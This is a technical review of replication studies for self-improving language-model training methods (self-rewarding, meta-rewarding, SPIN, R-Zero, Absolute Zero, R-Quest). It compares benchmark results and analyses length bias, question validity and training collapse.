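| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.45 | 19.82 | 21.66 | 20.24 | 21.53 | 12.7 to 21.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.72 | 17.98 | 18.97 | 26.15 | 25.48 | 6.3 to 12.8 |

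Four of the five models gained between 10 and 16 points on AlpacaEval 2. The 3B model scored below its starting point for two rounds, then finished 0.4 points above it. It may have been too weak to grade answers usefully, but the study did not measure how well each model graded.

The 70B run comes closest to the original experiment. After two rounds, the length of the original loop, its uncorrected win rate had risen by 15.4 points, from 12.8% to 28.2%. The original gain was 10.5 points, although the newer model and different evaluator make the comparison loose. The main doubt about the original result was whether longer answers explained most of the improvement. They can't for this model, because its length-controlled win rate rose by more than 13 points over the same two rounds.

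Later rounds usually added less. Qwen made all of its gain in the first two rounds, while the 8B Llama model made about three quarters of its gain in those rounds and the 70B model about seven eighths. Mistral was the exception, gaining seven points in the third round.

The way the training data was filtered may have raised all of these win rates. The researchers kept a grading example only if GPT-4o's scores ranked the answers in the same order as the dataset's own ratings, so the models learned to grade from examples that already matched the evaluator's rankings.

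### Better answers without much new ability

On tests with checkable answers, four rounds changed the 8B model very little. GSM8K rose from 53.0 to 55.0, ARC-Challenge from 53.1 to 53.8 and TruthfulQA from 50.5 to 51.8. HumanEval rose from 22.0 to 23.8, which is three more problems out of 164. Even on GSM8K, the largest of these tests, sampling error could produce a two-point difference. In the original experiment, Llama 2 70B's scores fell on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, so the re-run's results are slightly better. Both results fit the original conclusion that self-rewarding mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

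The gain seems to come from learning from the contrast between good and bad answers, which more than doubled the win rate. In another baseline from the same study, the 8B model also graded its own answers but then learned only to imitate the best of them. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 8.73% to a peak of 9.58%, then ended at 6.63%, below its starting point.

When GPT-4o-mini scored the 8B model's training pairs, the gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold over the four rounds, because the model's worst answers had improved along with its best. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that this leaves DPO with too little signal to learn from. Their variant can take the rejected answer from the model as it was before the loop, and the chosen one from a temporary model trained one step ahead. With a similar amount of computation, it reached 27.9% on the 8B model, against 19.9%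 for plain self-rewarding. On the 3B model, both methods reached only 3.4%. The researchers acknowledge that their variant can only amplify a gain that self-rewarding already produces.

### A re-run that scored answers by likelihood

Wang, He and colleagues (2024) obtained much worse results from self-rewarding in *CREAM*, where it was again the baseline for a new variant. They fine-tuned Llama-3 and Llama-2 models on about 3,400 human-written examples and then ran two rounds of the loop. Most of the prompts came, without answers, from the training sets of GSM8K, three sets of school science questions (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA) and SIQA, which asks about everyday social situations. They then measured exact-match accuracy on the five benchmarks' test questions.

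In their main experiments, the model did not read and grade its answers at all. Each answer's score was

$$r(y)=\log p_t(y)-\log p_0(y)$$

Here $p_t(y)$ and $p_0(y)$ are the answer's probabilities under the current model and the initial model, before any fine-tuning. Apart from the constant $\beta$, this is $s(y)$ in the DPO formula. Suppose training has raised one answer's log-probability from −42 to −40 and lowered another's from −29 to −30. The first scores 2 and the second −1, so the first wins, although the model is still far more likely to write the second. In the first round, the model has had only supervised fine-tuning, so the winners are the answers that fine-tuning on human-written examples made more likely.

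Wang, He and colleagues chose this score because they thought models of this size were too weak to follow a grading prompt. They also tried the prompt on Llama-3. The table gives average accuracy over the five benchmarks, starting from the model after supervised fine-tuning.

| Starting model | Source of the score | Before the loop | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Likelihood | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 |
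| Llama-3-8B | Grading prompt | 80.24 | 77.62 | 77.17 |
| Llama-3-8B without chat training | Likelihood | 34.52 | 33.62 | 35.55 |
| Llama-2-7B | Likelihood | 49.35 | 48.00 | 40.08 |
| Llama-2-13B | Likelihood | 55.41 | 54.88 | 49.33 |

With likelihood scores, Llama-3 gained half a point and both Llama-2 models scored lower. When the loop ran for longer, Llama-3's average also fell, dropping below its starting score to 79.32 in the third round and to 68.59 in the fifth.

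The scores the models gave to answers were unstable. After the first round, the new model and its predecessor ranked a pair of answers in the same order only 39% of the time, and after the next round 46%, while random ordering would give 50%. When rankings reverse this often, training pushes the model in one direction in one round and nearly the opposite direction in the next. *CREAM* proposes a variant that weakens the training signal when consecutive models disagree. After two rounds, this variant scored 83.37 on Llama-3 and 50.51 on Llama-2-7B.

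The collapse on Llama-2-7B also depended on how much each round changed the model. With a simple penalty on large changes in likelihood, its average after two rounds was 48.08 instead of 40.08. The model could learn from this kind of training, since it reached 59.35 when an external reward model and the benchmarks' correct answers supplied the training scores.

The grading prompt performed worse than likelihood on Llama-3, but this test omitted the grading examples that the original method included in its fine-tuning data. The original experiment also produced much worse results without those examples, so the test is weak evidence against the full method on 8B models.

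### How far the two studies disagree

Plain self-rewarding roughly doubled the win rates of several models in one study, while in the other, accuracy stayed flat or fell. Much of this apparent conflict comes from the choice of test. When Wang, He and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare answers, they compared their variant only with plain self-rewarding and with the version that used external scores. They did not compare plain self-rewarding with the starting model in this way, so their results don't contradict the higher win rates.

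The two studies share GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, on which the original experiment also reported scores.

| Run | Starting model | Source of the score | Rounds | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Llama 2 70B | Grading prompt | 2 | 60.3 to 57.7 | 57.5 to 53.1 |
| Five-model re-run | Llama-3.1-8B | Grading prompt | 4 | 53.0 to 55.0 | 53.1 to 53.8 |
| Exact-match re-run | Llama-3-8B | Grading prompt | 2 | 78.4 to 79.0 | 80.1 to 76.3 |
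| Exact-match re-run | Llama-3-8B | Likelihood | 2 | 78.4 to 77.5 | 80.1 to 81.2 |
| Exact-match re-run | Llama-2-7B | Likelihood | 2 | 23.9 to 22.1 | 48.5 to 34.5 |

On GSM8K, the gains in the two re-runs with a grading prompt differ by little more than a point. On ARC-Challenge, they differ by 4.6 points, and the score in the exact-match re-run fell by about as much as in the original experiment. The lack of grading examples may have contributed to that fall, but it can't fully explain it, because the score also fell in the original experiment, which had grading examples.

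The Llama-2 results are harder to reconcile with the rest. The 7B model lost about 14 points on each of the three science tests but less than 2 on GSM8K. The 13B model lost 15 points on GSM8K and between 4 and 6 on the science tests. Exact-match scoring rejects correct answers in an unexpected format, so formatting may account for some of the losses, but the scores alone don't show how much. Neither study tried a grading prompt on these models, so it is unclear whether they failed because Llama-2 was too weak or because likelihood was a poor score for it.

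The two studies therefore disagree less than they appear to from their headline numbers. With a grading prompt, neither found a substantial gain in accuracy on an 8B model, and only one tested whether answers to people's everyday requests improved.

### Two verdicts on Mistral-7B

The conflicting results for Mistral-7B are more puzzling, because both studies used a grading prompt, trained on grading examples and reported length-controlled win rates. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran three rounds of 4,000 prompts, with four answers to each. The win rate rose from 10.65% to 12.58% after one round but fell to 10.74% after three. In the five-model re-run, it rose from 12.72% to 26.15% after three rounds.

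The quality of the grading may explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues tested their model on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. When the model gave the two answers different grades, it graded the better one higher only about half the time, so its grades provided almost no useful training signal. The other group used different prompts, more answers to choose from and grading examples selected with GPT-4o's help. Any of these could have produced more informative training pairs, but neither group tested which one mattered. The two groups also used different evaluators, but that is unlikely to account for a 13-point gap in the gains.

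The same study compared the two ways a model can score itself. On newly generated pairs, the grading prompt and the likelihood score disagreed 49.5% of the time in the first round and 52.5% in the third, so they were nearly unrelated even though both came from the same weights. Likelihood scoring worked better for this model, raising its win rate from 10.66% to 14.15%. Its GSM8K score stayed at about 37.5, so likelihood scoring does not always lower accuracy the way it did on Llama-2.

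On RewardBench, the model was right more often when both scores ranked the same answer higher. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained the model to make the two scores agree and used only the pairs on which they did. This raised the win rate from 10.81% to 24.92%, so plain self-rewarding may have failed on their Mistral model because its scores were poor, rather than because the model had no room to improve.

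Their run on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a version that had already been trained as an assistant, shows how misleading the uncorrected win rate can be:

| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Before the loop | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected win rate | 16.14% | 28.44% |
| Length-controlled win rate | 23.52% | 24.01% |
| Average answer length | 1,549 | 2,871 |

The uncorrected rate rose by 12.3 points, more than in the original self-rewarding experiment, but the length-controlled rate rose by only half a point. In the five-model re-run, the 8B Llama model's answers grew from 1,324 to 1,882 characters, but its length-controlled rate still rose by 11 points. Longer answers can account for nearly all of the first model's apparent gain and a modest part of the Llama model's.

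### Self-rewarding as the baseline for meta-rewarding

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* includes another re-run of self-rewarding as a baseline, though not a fully independent one. Over four rounds, self-rewarding raised the length-controlled win rate of the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 25.5% to 35.5%, while the average answer stayed close to 2,000 characters. The gain of 10.0 points is similar to the 11.2 points that the five-model re-run found on Llama-3.1-8B, although that model started from a much lower score. Different teams did the two re-runs, using different data and evaluators.

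The case for the meta-judge, which compares the model's own gradings, depends on how much it adds to this baseline.

| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, self-rewarding | 25.5 | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2, meta-rewarding | 25.5 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 35.5 | 39.4 |
| Arena-Hard, self-rewarding | 24.2 | 23.2 | 26.3 | 28.2 | 27.3 |
| Arena-Hard, meta-rewarding | 24.2 | 25.1 | 27.4 | 27.6 | 29.1 |

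Meta-rewarding finished 1.8 points ahead of self-rewarding on Arena-Hard, but the 95% interval around each score extends about two points either way, and self-rewarding was slightly ahead after three rounds. The benchmark therefore provides no clear evidence that the meta-judge helped.

AlpacaEval 2 shows a larger final gap of four points, but oddly, most of it opened in the fourth round, two rounds after the researchers had stopped training the judge. Meta-rewarding led by only 0.6 points after the third round. If each of the 805 prompts counts as a win or loss and the two scores are independent, the final gap has a 95% interval of nearly five points either way. Comparing the answers prompt by prompt would probably narrow the interval.

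The two runs differed in more than the meta-judge. In the last round, the length-control parameter $\rho$ was 0.1 for self-rewarding and 0.4 for meta-rewarding, and the runs also used different settings and training lengths in earlier rounds. A self-rewarding run with $\rho$ at 0.3 in the last round reached 35.8%, so that change alone doesn't close the gap, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of judge training.

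The meta-judge also did not clearly make the model a better judge. When each final model picked the best and worst of its own answers, the self-rewarding model agreed with GPT-4 64.4% of the time and the meta-rewarding model 64.5%. On 170 pairs that GPT-4 had selected, the meta-rewarding model agreed more often, at 57.4% against 53.0%, but that is too few pairs to establish a difference of that size.

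All of these results come from the team that introduced meta-rewarding. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys work on models that evaluate other judgments, but it cites the original win rates as evidence for the method and so adds no independent support. A useful re-run would give both methods the same length settings and repeat each with several random seeds, since the effect is only a few points.

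### Training a judge on answers of known order

In the self-rewarding baseline, the judge's agreement with human rankings fell from 63.2% before the first round to 61.5% after the fourth. In meta-rewarding, the meta-judge was the same model as the judge, so it shared the judge's biases.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) used a different source of labels. Its loop has a questioner, a solver and a separate judge that scores the solver's answers. The judge learns from pairs of answers that the researchers ranked in advance by how the system produced them, without using the judge's scores. In one kind of pair, the solver's answer ranks above the questioner's answer to the same question, because only the solver was trained to answer. In the other, the questioner splits a task into parts, the solver answers each part and the questioner combines the results. This combined answer ranks above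 one that the solver wrote in a single attempt.

These rankings were often wrong at first. Claude Opus 4.8, when shown the pairs, preferred the solver's answer to the questioner's in 87.9% of cases in the first round and in about 66% later on. It preferred the combined answer in only 21.1% of cases in the first round, but in more than 50% by the fourth round and 70% to 80% later, apparently because the solver had become good enough at the parts. Even so, removing the combined answers from the judge's training hurt results more than removing the other pairs.

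To measure the value of training the judge, Chu and colleagues ran the same loop on Qwen3-4B-Base with the judge frozen. The scores are averages over tests with checkable answers and over open-ended tests, such as AlpacaEval 2 and creative writing.

| | Checkable tests | Open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| After the loop, judge frozen | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| After the loop, judge trained | 54.38 | 20.81 |

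With a frozen judge, the model still made about four fifths of the gain on checkable tests and three fifths on open-ended ones. The two runs stayed close for three rounds, then the one with the frozen judge levelled off while the other kept improving through the tenth. Training the judge therefore seems to matter most in long loops, so its effect would be easy to miss in experiments of two or three rounds. The final figures may all be slightly too high, because they come from each run's best checkpoint, chosen by its benchmark scores.

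Chu and colleagues also report that the trained judge did better on RM-Bench, a separate benchmark for reward models. This suggests that it learned something more general than patterns specific to one solver. But the judge was Skywork-Reward-V2, a specialised reward model already trained on a large outside collection of preferences before the loop began. In self-rewarding and meta-rewarding, the language model has to learn to judge its own work well with far less help. Chu and colleagues leave that kind of judge to future work.

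### SPIN on conversational tests

SPIN, which trains a model to prefer a dataset's answers to its own, did poorly as a baseline in the five-model study. Wang, Wang and colleagues ran it for four rounds on Llama-3.1-8B:

| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 8.73 | 5.63 | 7.09 | 4.97 | 8.93 |
| Arena-Hard | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
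| MT-Bench | 4.81 | 4.68 | 5.01 | 4.76 | 5.11 |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval 2 | 1,324 | 1,712 | 1,150 | 1,705 | 1,404 |

SPIN ended about where it began on AlpacaEval 2, lower on Arena-Hard and slightly higher on MT-Bench. The researchers also tried a version that rejected the lowest-scoring of several answers, to match how self-rewarding selects them. It scored 9.82% on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.7 on Arena-Hard, the same Arena-Hard score as SPIN.

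According to the theory of Chen and colleagues, a model that already matches its dataset should gain nothing from SPIN. This could explain the flat result, since the model had already had supervised training on answers from the same collections. But its answer lengths swung by hundreds of characters from round to round, as if each round overshot the dataset and the next overcorrected, and a model that matched the dataset would not do this. Smaller training steps might have prevented the swings, and Chen and colleagues did reduce their step size in later rounds.

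The re-run also differed from the original experiment in ways that could easily have weakened SPIN. It used roughly a tenth as many prompts per round and the same training settings for all the DPO-based methods in the study. Its target answers came from a mix of sources, while the original's came only from UltraChat.

Most importantly, the two experiments measured different things. More than three quarters of SPIN's original gain came from GSM8K and TruthfulQA, but the five-model study reported no SPIN scores on either test, though it used both for self-rewarding. That study's results cast doubt on whether SPIN improves a model's conversation, which the original experiment did not claim to measure with its six automatic tests. The rise from 58.1 to 63.2 on those six tests still needs to be checked with a separate re-run.

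## Re-runs of methods in which a model writes or labels its own problems

When Huang and colleagues ran R-Zero for a fourth round, the average maths score of Qwen3-4B-Base dropped from 49.07 to 46.52, still about four points above its score before training. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero on the same model for ten rounds in *Questioning the Questions*. The model's average over seven maths tests rose from 46.17 to 49.10 by the third round, then fell to 34.60 by the tenth, 11.57 points below its starting score.

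Two of the paper's seven authors, Chengsong Huang and Jiaxin Huang, also worked on R-Zero, so the team is unlikely to have run it badly by accident. But the paper proposes a successor, R-Quest, which looks better if R-Zero declines steeply. There is little doubt that R-Zero does decline, because the original experiments had already shown the decline beginning. The estimate of its size comes from one model and a team that partly overlaps with R-Zero's.

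### A smaller gain from a higher start

Even at its best, R-Zero gained much less in the re-run than in the original:

| Test | Original, before | Original, after | Re-run, before | Re-run, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | 45.70 | 57.27 | 47.34 | 54.84 |
| Minerva | 38.24 | 52.94 | 51.84 | 54.78 |
| MATH-500 | 68.20 | 79.60 | 74.20 | 76.20 |
| GSM8K | 87.79 | 92.12 | 88.63 | 92.42 |
| OlympiadBench | 41.04 | 44.59 | 39.11 | 42.37 |
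| AIME 2025 | 10.30 | 9.60 | 11.35 | 12.29 |
| AIME 2024 | 6.70 | 13.40 | 10.73 | 10.83 |
| Average | 42.57 | 49.93 | 46.17 | 49.10 |

The final averages differ by less than a point. The gain shrank from 7.36 points to 2.93, mainly because the starting model scored 3.60 points higher in the re-run. More than half of that difference comes from Minerva, a set of undergraduate-level problems.

Both teams tested the same untrained model, so the difference must come from the evaluation, such as the prompt or the way a program extracts the final answer. If the original evaluation rejected the untrained model's correct answers because of their format, part of the original gain came from learning to put answers in the expected format. The re-run also slightly favors R-Zero, because Li and colleagues report the best of five rounds, which they chose using the same benchmark scores.

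### Broken and repeated questions

To find out why R-Zero deteriorated, Li and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each of the first five rounds and had GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, check whether they were valid. An invalid question might omit a condition, leave a definition ambiguous or contradict itself. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

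R-Zero's filter made this worse because it doesn't separate hard questions from flawed ones. It keeps questions on which the solver's answers partly agree, and only 27.6% of those that passed it in the fifth round were valid. The filter drops a sound question as too easy if the solver gives the same answer nine times out of ten. It may keep a question with a missing condition, because the solver's answers to it may be evenly split. Huang and colleagues had expected the filter to remove bad questions, since very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous. Over three rounds the filter did help, raising the maths average from 47.35 to 49.07.

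The questions also became repetitive. In a sample of 200 from the fifth round's training data, the three most common types made up 59.5%. R-Zero penalizes repetition, but it groups questions by BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, and sets the penalty in proportion to the size of the group. If 44 questions in a batch of 200 pose the same task, each loses 0.22 from its reward when they form one group, but only 0.01 when differences in wording split them into 22 pairs. In the actual sample, the largest type was split across 22 groups.

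Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, found the same narrowing with a different measure. Mishra divided a standard set of maths problems into 128 regions of similar meaning, then assigned each generated question to the nearest region. The untrained model's questions covered 89 regions, while R-Zero's covered 65. The ten most common regions held 61.2% of the untrained model's questions and 79.5% of R-Zero's. Almost all the questions in the largest region were variations on one exercise, which asks for the smallest $n$ that makes a polynomial such as $x^n + x^{n-1} + \dots + 1$ divisible by another polynomial.

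Li and colleagues then tested whether invalid questions harm the solver. They started with a set of 766 valid and 507 invalid questions and had GPT-5.6 Sol repair the invalid ones, changing their topic and difficulty as little as possible. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on the original set and another on the repaired set. The model averaged 46.54 with the original set and 49.91 with the repaired one.

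The model started at 46.17, so the invalid questions removed nearly all of the gain. They did not push the score below its starting point, so this experiment explains the lost improvement better than it explains the collapse. In this experiment 40% of the questions were invalid, well below the 72% in R-Zero's filtered data by the fifth round, and a longer run on worse data might lower the score further. The repaired questions may also have been better in other ways, because a much stronger model had rewritten them.

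### When the majority is almost always wrong

Self-written problems need correct pseudo-labels as well as valid questions. By the third round of the original R-Zero experiments, only 63% of the majority answers matched GPT-4o's. Accuracy fell much further in the ten-round re-run. Li and colleagues checked the majority answers to valid questions only, counting missing answers as wrong, and found that just 2.06% were correct by the tenth round, which would be two questions out of 97.

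By then the loop was rewarding the solver for agreeing with answers that were almost never right. Bad questions can't fully explain the bad labels, because the share of valid questions had recovered slightly, to 49.0%. The solver had become unable to answer even the valid questions that its questioner wrote.

*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) reports a similar decline in a visual agent that learns from questions on which its questioner and solver agree. Benchmark scores peaked around the fifth and sixth rounds, then fell. A judge rated 68.5% of the questions good in the first round, 58.7% in the fifth and 43.6% in the eighth. The paper attributes the falling scores to the worsening training data, and argues that agreement stops being a useful filter once both models have drifted. The timing fits that explanation, but the two trends alone can't show which caused the other.

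Majority voting can also be unstable when people supply the problems. In its survey of related work, *From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat and colleagues) among analyses showing that prolonged training of this kind can end in collapse. That work trains models on their own most plausible answers to existing problems, so a faulty questioner can't be the cause of the collapse.

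### The same average from different tests

Li and colleagues also ran R-Zero on OctoThinker-3B, which is based on Meta's Llama, and added two code benchmarks that the original experiments did not include. The table gives gains in points over the starting model. The re-run figures again come from the best of five rounds.

| | Qwen3-4B, original | Qwen3-4B, re-run | OctoThinker-3B, original | OctoThinker-3B, re-run |
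|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 7.36 | 2.93 | 2.68 | 3.35 |
| General reasoning | 4.81 | 2.42 | 3.65 | 5.80 |
| Code | – | 0.48 | – | 0.47 |

R-Zero's maths gain on OctoThinker was slightly larger in the re-run than in the original, but it came from different tests. More than half of the original gain came from AMC, which rose by nearly ten points, while MATH-500 fell slightly. In the re-run, AMC rose by only half a point, and most of the gain came from MATH-500, GSM8K and Minerva, which each rose by about seven points. The starting model's MATH-500 score was also 13 points lower in the re-run, so the two teams may have used different versions of the model or different evaluation settings. The re-run supports the claim that R-Zero improves this model's maths scores, but not any claim about which kind of maths improves.

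R-Zero's loop did very little for code. Qwen's gain on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, was two problems out of 164, and its score on the other code benchmark fell slightly. With R-Quest's checks on the questions added, the same maths-only training raised the code average by 3.9 points on Qwen and 5.2 on OctoThinker. Maths practice can therefore improve code, at least when the questions are sound, so training only on maths doesn't fully explain R-Zero's failure to do so.

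### Summaries and stories

Tasks without a single right answer are a harder test for these methods. Wang, Shi and colleagues compared models trained with R-Zero and Absolute Zero to the same models before that training, on summarising documents and writing stories. GPT-4o judged each pair of texts in both orders. The researchers also compared the untrained model with itself to show what score to expect when there is no difference. The summarisation figures are averages over five benchmarks, and the writing figures are overall ratings on two benchmarks, WritingBench and WritingPrompts (a set of story prompts).

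| Share of comparisons won against the untrained model | Summaries, 4B | Summaries, 8B | WritingPrompts, 4B | WritingPrompts, 8B | WritingBench, 4B | WritingBench, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 51.7% | 51.8% | 51.2% | 51.5% | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| R-Zero | 51.9% | 51.5% | 48.8% | 52.2% | 46.5% | 52.0% |
| Absolute Zero | 61.5% | 59.0% | 54.0% | 56.4% | 55.2% | 58.1% |
| SpyRL | 73.9% | 75.4% | 81.3% | 76.5% | 75.1% | 78.1% |

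R-Zero made no difference to the summaries and, on the smaller Qwen3 model, made the stories slightly worse. Absolute Zero improved both somewhat. With the 4B model, its summaries also overlapped more with the reference summaries on all five benchmarks, so the evidence of improvement doesn't depend entirely on GPT-4o's judgments.

Wang, Shi and colleagues' own method, SpyRL, is a game in which five copies of the model write a text and vote on which of them saw an incomplete prompt. Its high win rates show that the models had plenty of room to improve, but SpyRL was trained on the same kinds of task as the tests, which makes gains easier to achieve. When the researchers trained it on maths instead, it won only 40.9% of story comparisons and between 42% and 46% on the summary benchmarks. Maths training can therefore make a model's writing worse, and R-Zero's near-even win rate is not especially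 bad by comparison.

The researchers' explanation is that R-Zero and Absolute Zero need checkable answers to determine whether a task is too easy or too hard. This fits R-Zero's results better than Absolute Zero's, because Absolute Zero still improved the summaries.

*Dr. Zero* (2026), a self-play method that trains search agents without a curated set of questions and answers, raises a similar concern. It argues that earlier methods often do poorly on open-domain questions because they lack varied data and access to tools. It reports that its own agents match or beat strong supervised baselines, but this is evidence for a version of the loop redesigned around search, not for R-Zero as published.

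### Absolute Zero on newer models

The original Absolute Zero experiments used Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B. Huang and colleagues later included the method as a baseline for R-Zero, on Qwen3 and OctoThinker:

| Starting model | Maths, before | Maths, after | General reasoning, before | General reasoning, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.57 | 46.42 | 26.34 | 29.33 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.64 | 52.68 | 31.98 | 34.40 |
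| OctoThinker-3B | 26.64 | 27.23 | 7.47 | 16.03 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.41 | 36.60 | 11.70 | 18.40 |

Absolute Zero raised maths scores by about four points on Qwen3, but by only 0.6 and 0.2 points on the OctoThinker models, which is no clear gain. The original study had also found a smaller gain on Llama than on Qwen, so both studies suggest that the gain depends on model family. The large gains on general reasoning may partly reflect better-formatted answers, as with R-Zero on the same models. The team that ran these tests used Absolute Zero as a baseline for its own competing method, so the positive results on Qwen3 are more trustworthy than the near-zero ones on OctoThinker.

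*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) studied Absolute Zero on two of its original starting models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and 7B, measuring pass@k on two code benchmarks and AIME. The trained models did better than the untrained ones with few attempts per problem but worse with many. The gain in single-answer accuracy therefore replicated, but it seemed to come more from greater consistency than from new problem-solving ability. The untrained models' lead with many attempts was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that training made any problem harder to solve.

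Measurements of the entropy of the models' output, or how varied their word choices are, also fit this reading. Entropy fell during training, but more slowly when the questioner was not trained, perhaps because a single set of weights then had only one role to learn.

Chae and colleagues also replaced Absolute Zero's questioner reward with one like R-Zero's, which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. This lowered final validation accuracy by 2%. They conclude that R-Zero's gains must come from its other components. A simpler possibility is that the two methods suit different rewards, since Absolute Zero's labels stay correct even on tasks the solver rarely gets right.

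If bad questions and bad votes cause R-Zero's collapse, Absolute Zero should be less likely to collapse, because running the code removes most of both. It could still suffer from repetition. A ten-round comparison of the two on one model would test this.

### Scores that several papers share

R-Zero and Absolute Zero appear as baselines in many papers, so their gains can look more widely replicated than they are. *Agent0* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 49.1 for R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base, and the R-Zero paper (Huang and colleagues) reports 49.07. Five of the seven individual scores also match after rounding. For Absolute Zero on the same model, three of the seven scores in the two papers match after rounding, a fourth is within a tenth of a point, and the averages are nearly identical. The two papers therefore contain at most one independent result for Absolute Zero on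 Qwen3.

Mishra reports re-implementing R-Zero under the same conditions as Prism, the method the paper introduces. But all seven R-Zero scores match the published ones to two decimal places. The training described also uses a different number of rounds and of steps per round than the original, so a separate run would be very unlikely to produce the same seven scores. Mishra says that the scores for Absolute Zero and two other methods come from earlier publications. The measurements of question diversity are new, but the R-Zero benchmark scores should not count as a replication.

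The same problem affects the maths results in *From RLVR to RLSVR*. Wang, Shi and colleagues state that they trained Absolute Zero themselves in a maths setting, but their scores for it match those in *Agent0* in all fifteen places where the two papers report the same test on the same size of model. Their R-Zero scores don't match the published ones. Averaged over seven maths tests, these rise from 42.0 to 44.3, a gain of 2.3 points, which is close to the 2.9 in the re-run by Li and colleagues. This is only weak support for the smaller gain in that re-run, because the origin of the Absolute Zero scores is in doubt. The doubt doesn't extend to the comparisons of summaries and stories, because they have no counterpart in the earlier papers.

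The untrained model's scores vary as well. Qwen3-4B-Base averages 40.3 on the same seven tests in Mishra's table, 42.6 in the R-Zero and *Agent0* papers, and 46.2 in the re-run by Li and colleagues. This six-point spread is twice R-Zero's gain in that re-run. Much of the shortfall in Mishra's average comes from GSM8K, where the untrained model scores 72.6, against about 88 in the other papers. Subtracting Mishra's starting score from Li and colleagues' final score would give R-Zero a gain of nearly nine points.

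### Checks on the questions

R-Quest adds checks for validity and repetition to R-Zero. Before the loop begins, GPT-5.6 Sol marks a set of R-Zero's questions as valid or invalid and solves the valid ones. The starting model then trains on these examples and becomes the first solver. This training rewards it for giving the right answer or rejecting an invalid question, and penalizes it for rejecting a valid one.

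During the loop, the solver examines each new question nine times. If a share $u$ of its responses reject the question and $u$ is more than half, the questioner's reward is $\tfrac12 - u$, which is negative. Otherwise the solver answers the question afresh, and the reward depends on the share $s$ of answers that agree with the majority:

$$g \cdot \min(s,\,1-s)$$

The factor $g$ is 1 if the question passes a check for repetition and 0 if it fails. A frozen copy of the starting model compares the question with eight others chosen at random, and the question fails if it matches any of them. The penalty grows quickly as one type of question becomes common, even if the wording varies. A question has about a 43% chance of passing if a tenth of the other questions share its type, and a 6% chance if three tenths do.

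Li and colleagues tested each check separately on Qwen3-4B-Base:

| Method | Best average in five rounds | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.17 | – |
| R-Zero | 49.10 | 34.60 |
| Repetition check only | 50.27 | Late collapse |
| Validity check only | 51.02 | Above the starting model |
| R-Quest, both checks | 51.64 | 51.92 |

R-Zero lost 14.5 points between its peak and the tenth round. The full method avoided this loss and improved slightly on its own five-round best. With the validity check alone, the score declined a little but stayed above the starting model's, so this check prevented at least 11.6 points of the loss. The repetition check raised the early peak but did not prevent the collapse. Using 16 comparisons instead of eight made this check stricter and reduced repetition further, but lowered the maths scores. Li and colleagues suspect that the stricter check began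 to exclude harder versions of useful exercises.

The validity check makes many mistakes. On held-out questions, the solver from the tenth round rejected 86.4% of the invalid ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on valid and invalid questions, was 72.9%, which implies that it accepted only about 59% of the valid ones. Losing this many valid questions is tolerable because the questioner can always write more.

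R-Quest still uses majority votes as labels, but they remained much more reliable than R-Zero's. In the tenth round, 54.7% of the majority answers to valid questions were correct, against 2.06% for R-Zero. However, a tenth of the solver's training data in every round came from the initial set that GPT-5.6 Sol had labelled, which included correct answers. R-Quest therefore shows that a small, fixed supply of outside information can keep the loop stable for ten rounds, but not that the model could have done this alone. GPT-5.6 Sol also supplied the validity ratings used to assess R-Quest's questions, so those ratings, unlike the benchmark scores, partly measure how well the solver learned GPT-5.6 Sol's standards.

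### Diversity, human examples and outside documents

Other methods address the same weaknesses, but most have results only from short runs. Li and colleagues compared R-Zero with R-Diverse and OCNR, two methods that reward the questioner for novelty. Over five rounds, R-Diverse's best average was 49.82 and OCNR's was 49.57, both less than a point above R-Zero's 49.10. R-Zero had not yet lost much in those rounds, so there was little benefit to measure from preventing collapse.

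Mishra's Prism rewards questions in regions that earlier rounds neglected. Its questions covered 107 of the 128 regions, against 65 for R-Zero, so the reward clearly broadened the questions. Its effect on the solver is less certain. Prism scored 81.02 on MATH-500, 1.42 points above the copied R-Zero score. However, the evaluation is described as using one answer to each of 500 problems, so every score should be a multiple of 0.2, and 81.02 is not. The score also varied from 78.32 to 81.02 across four settings of the reward's strength.

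Removing a diversity control can do more obvious harm. Without its repetition penalty, R-Zero's maths average fell from 49.07 to 45.76. Agent0 combines a similar loop with a Python interpreter, and its average fell from 58.2 to 47.9 without the penalty. Its starting model, Qwen3-8B-Base, scored higher than that (53.2) with the same interpreter and no training. The penalty is based on shared wording and may be easy to evade, but both methods scored higher with it.

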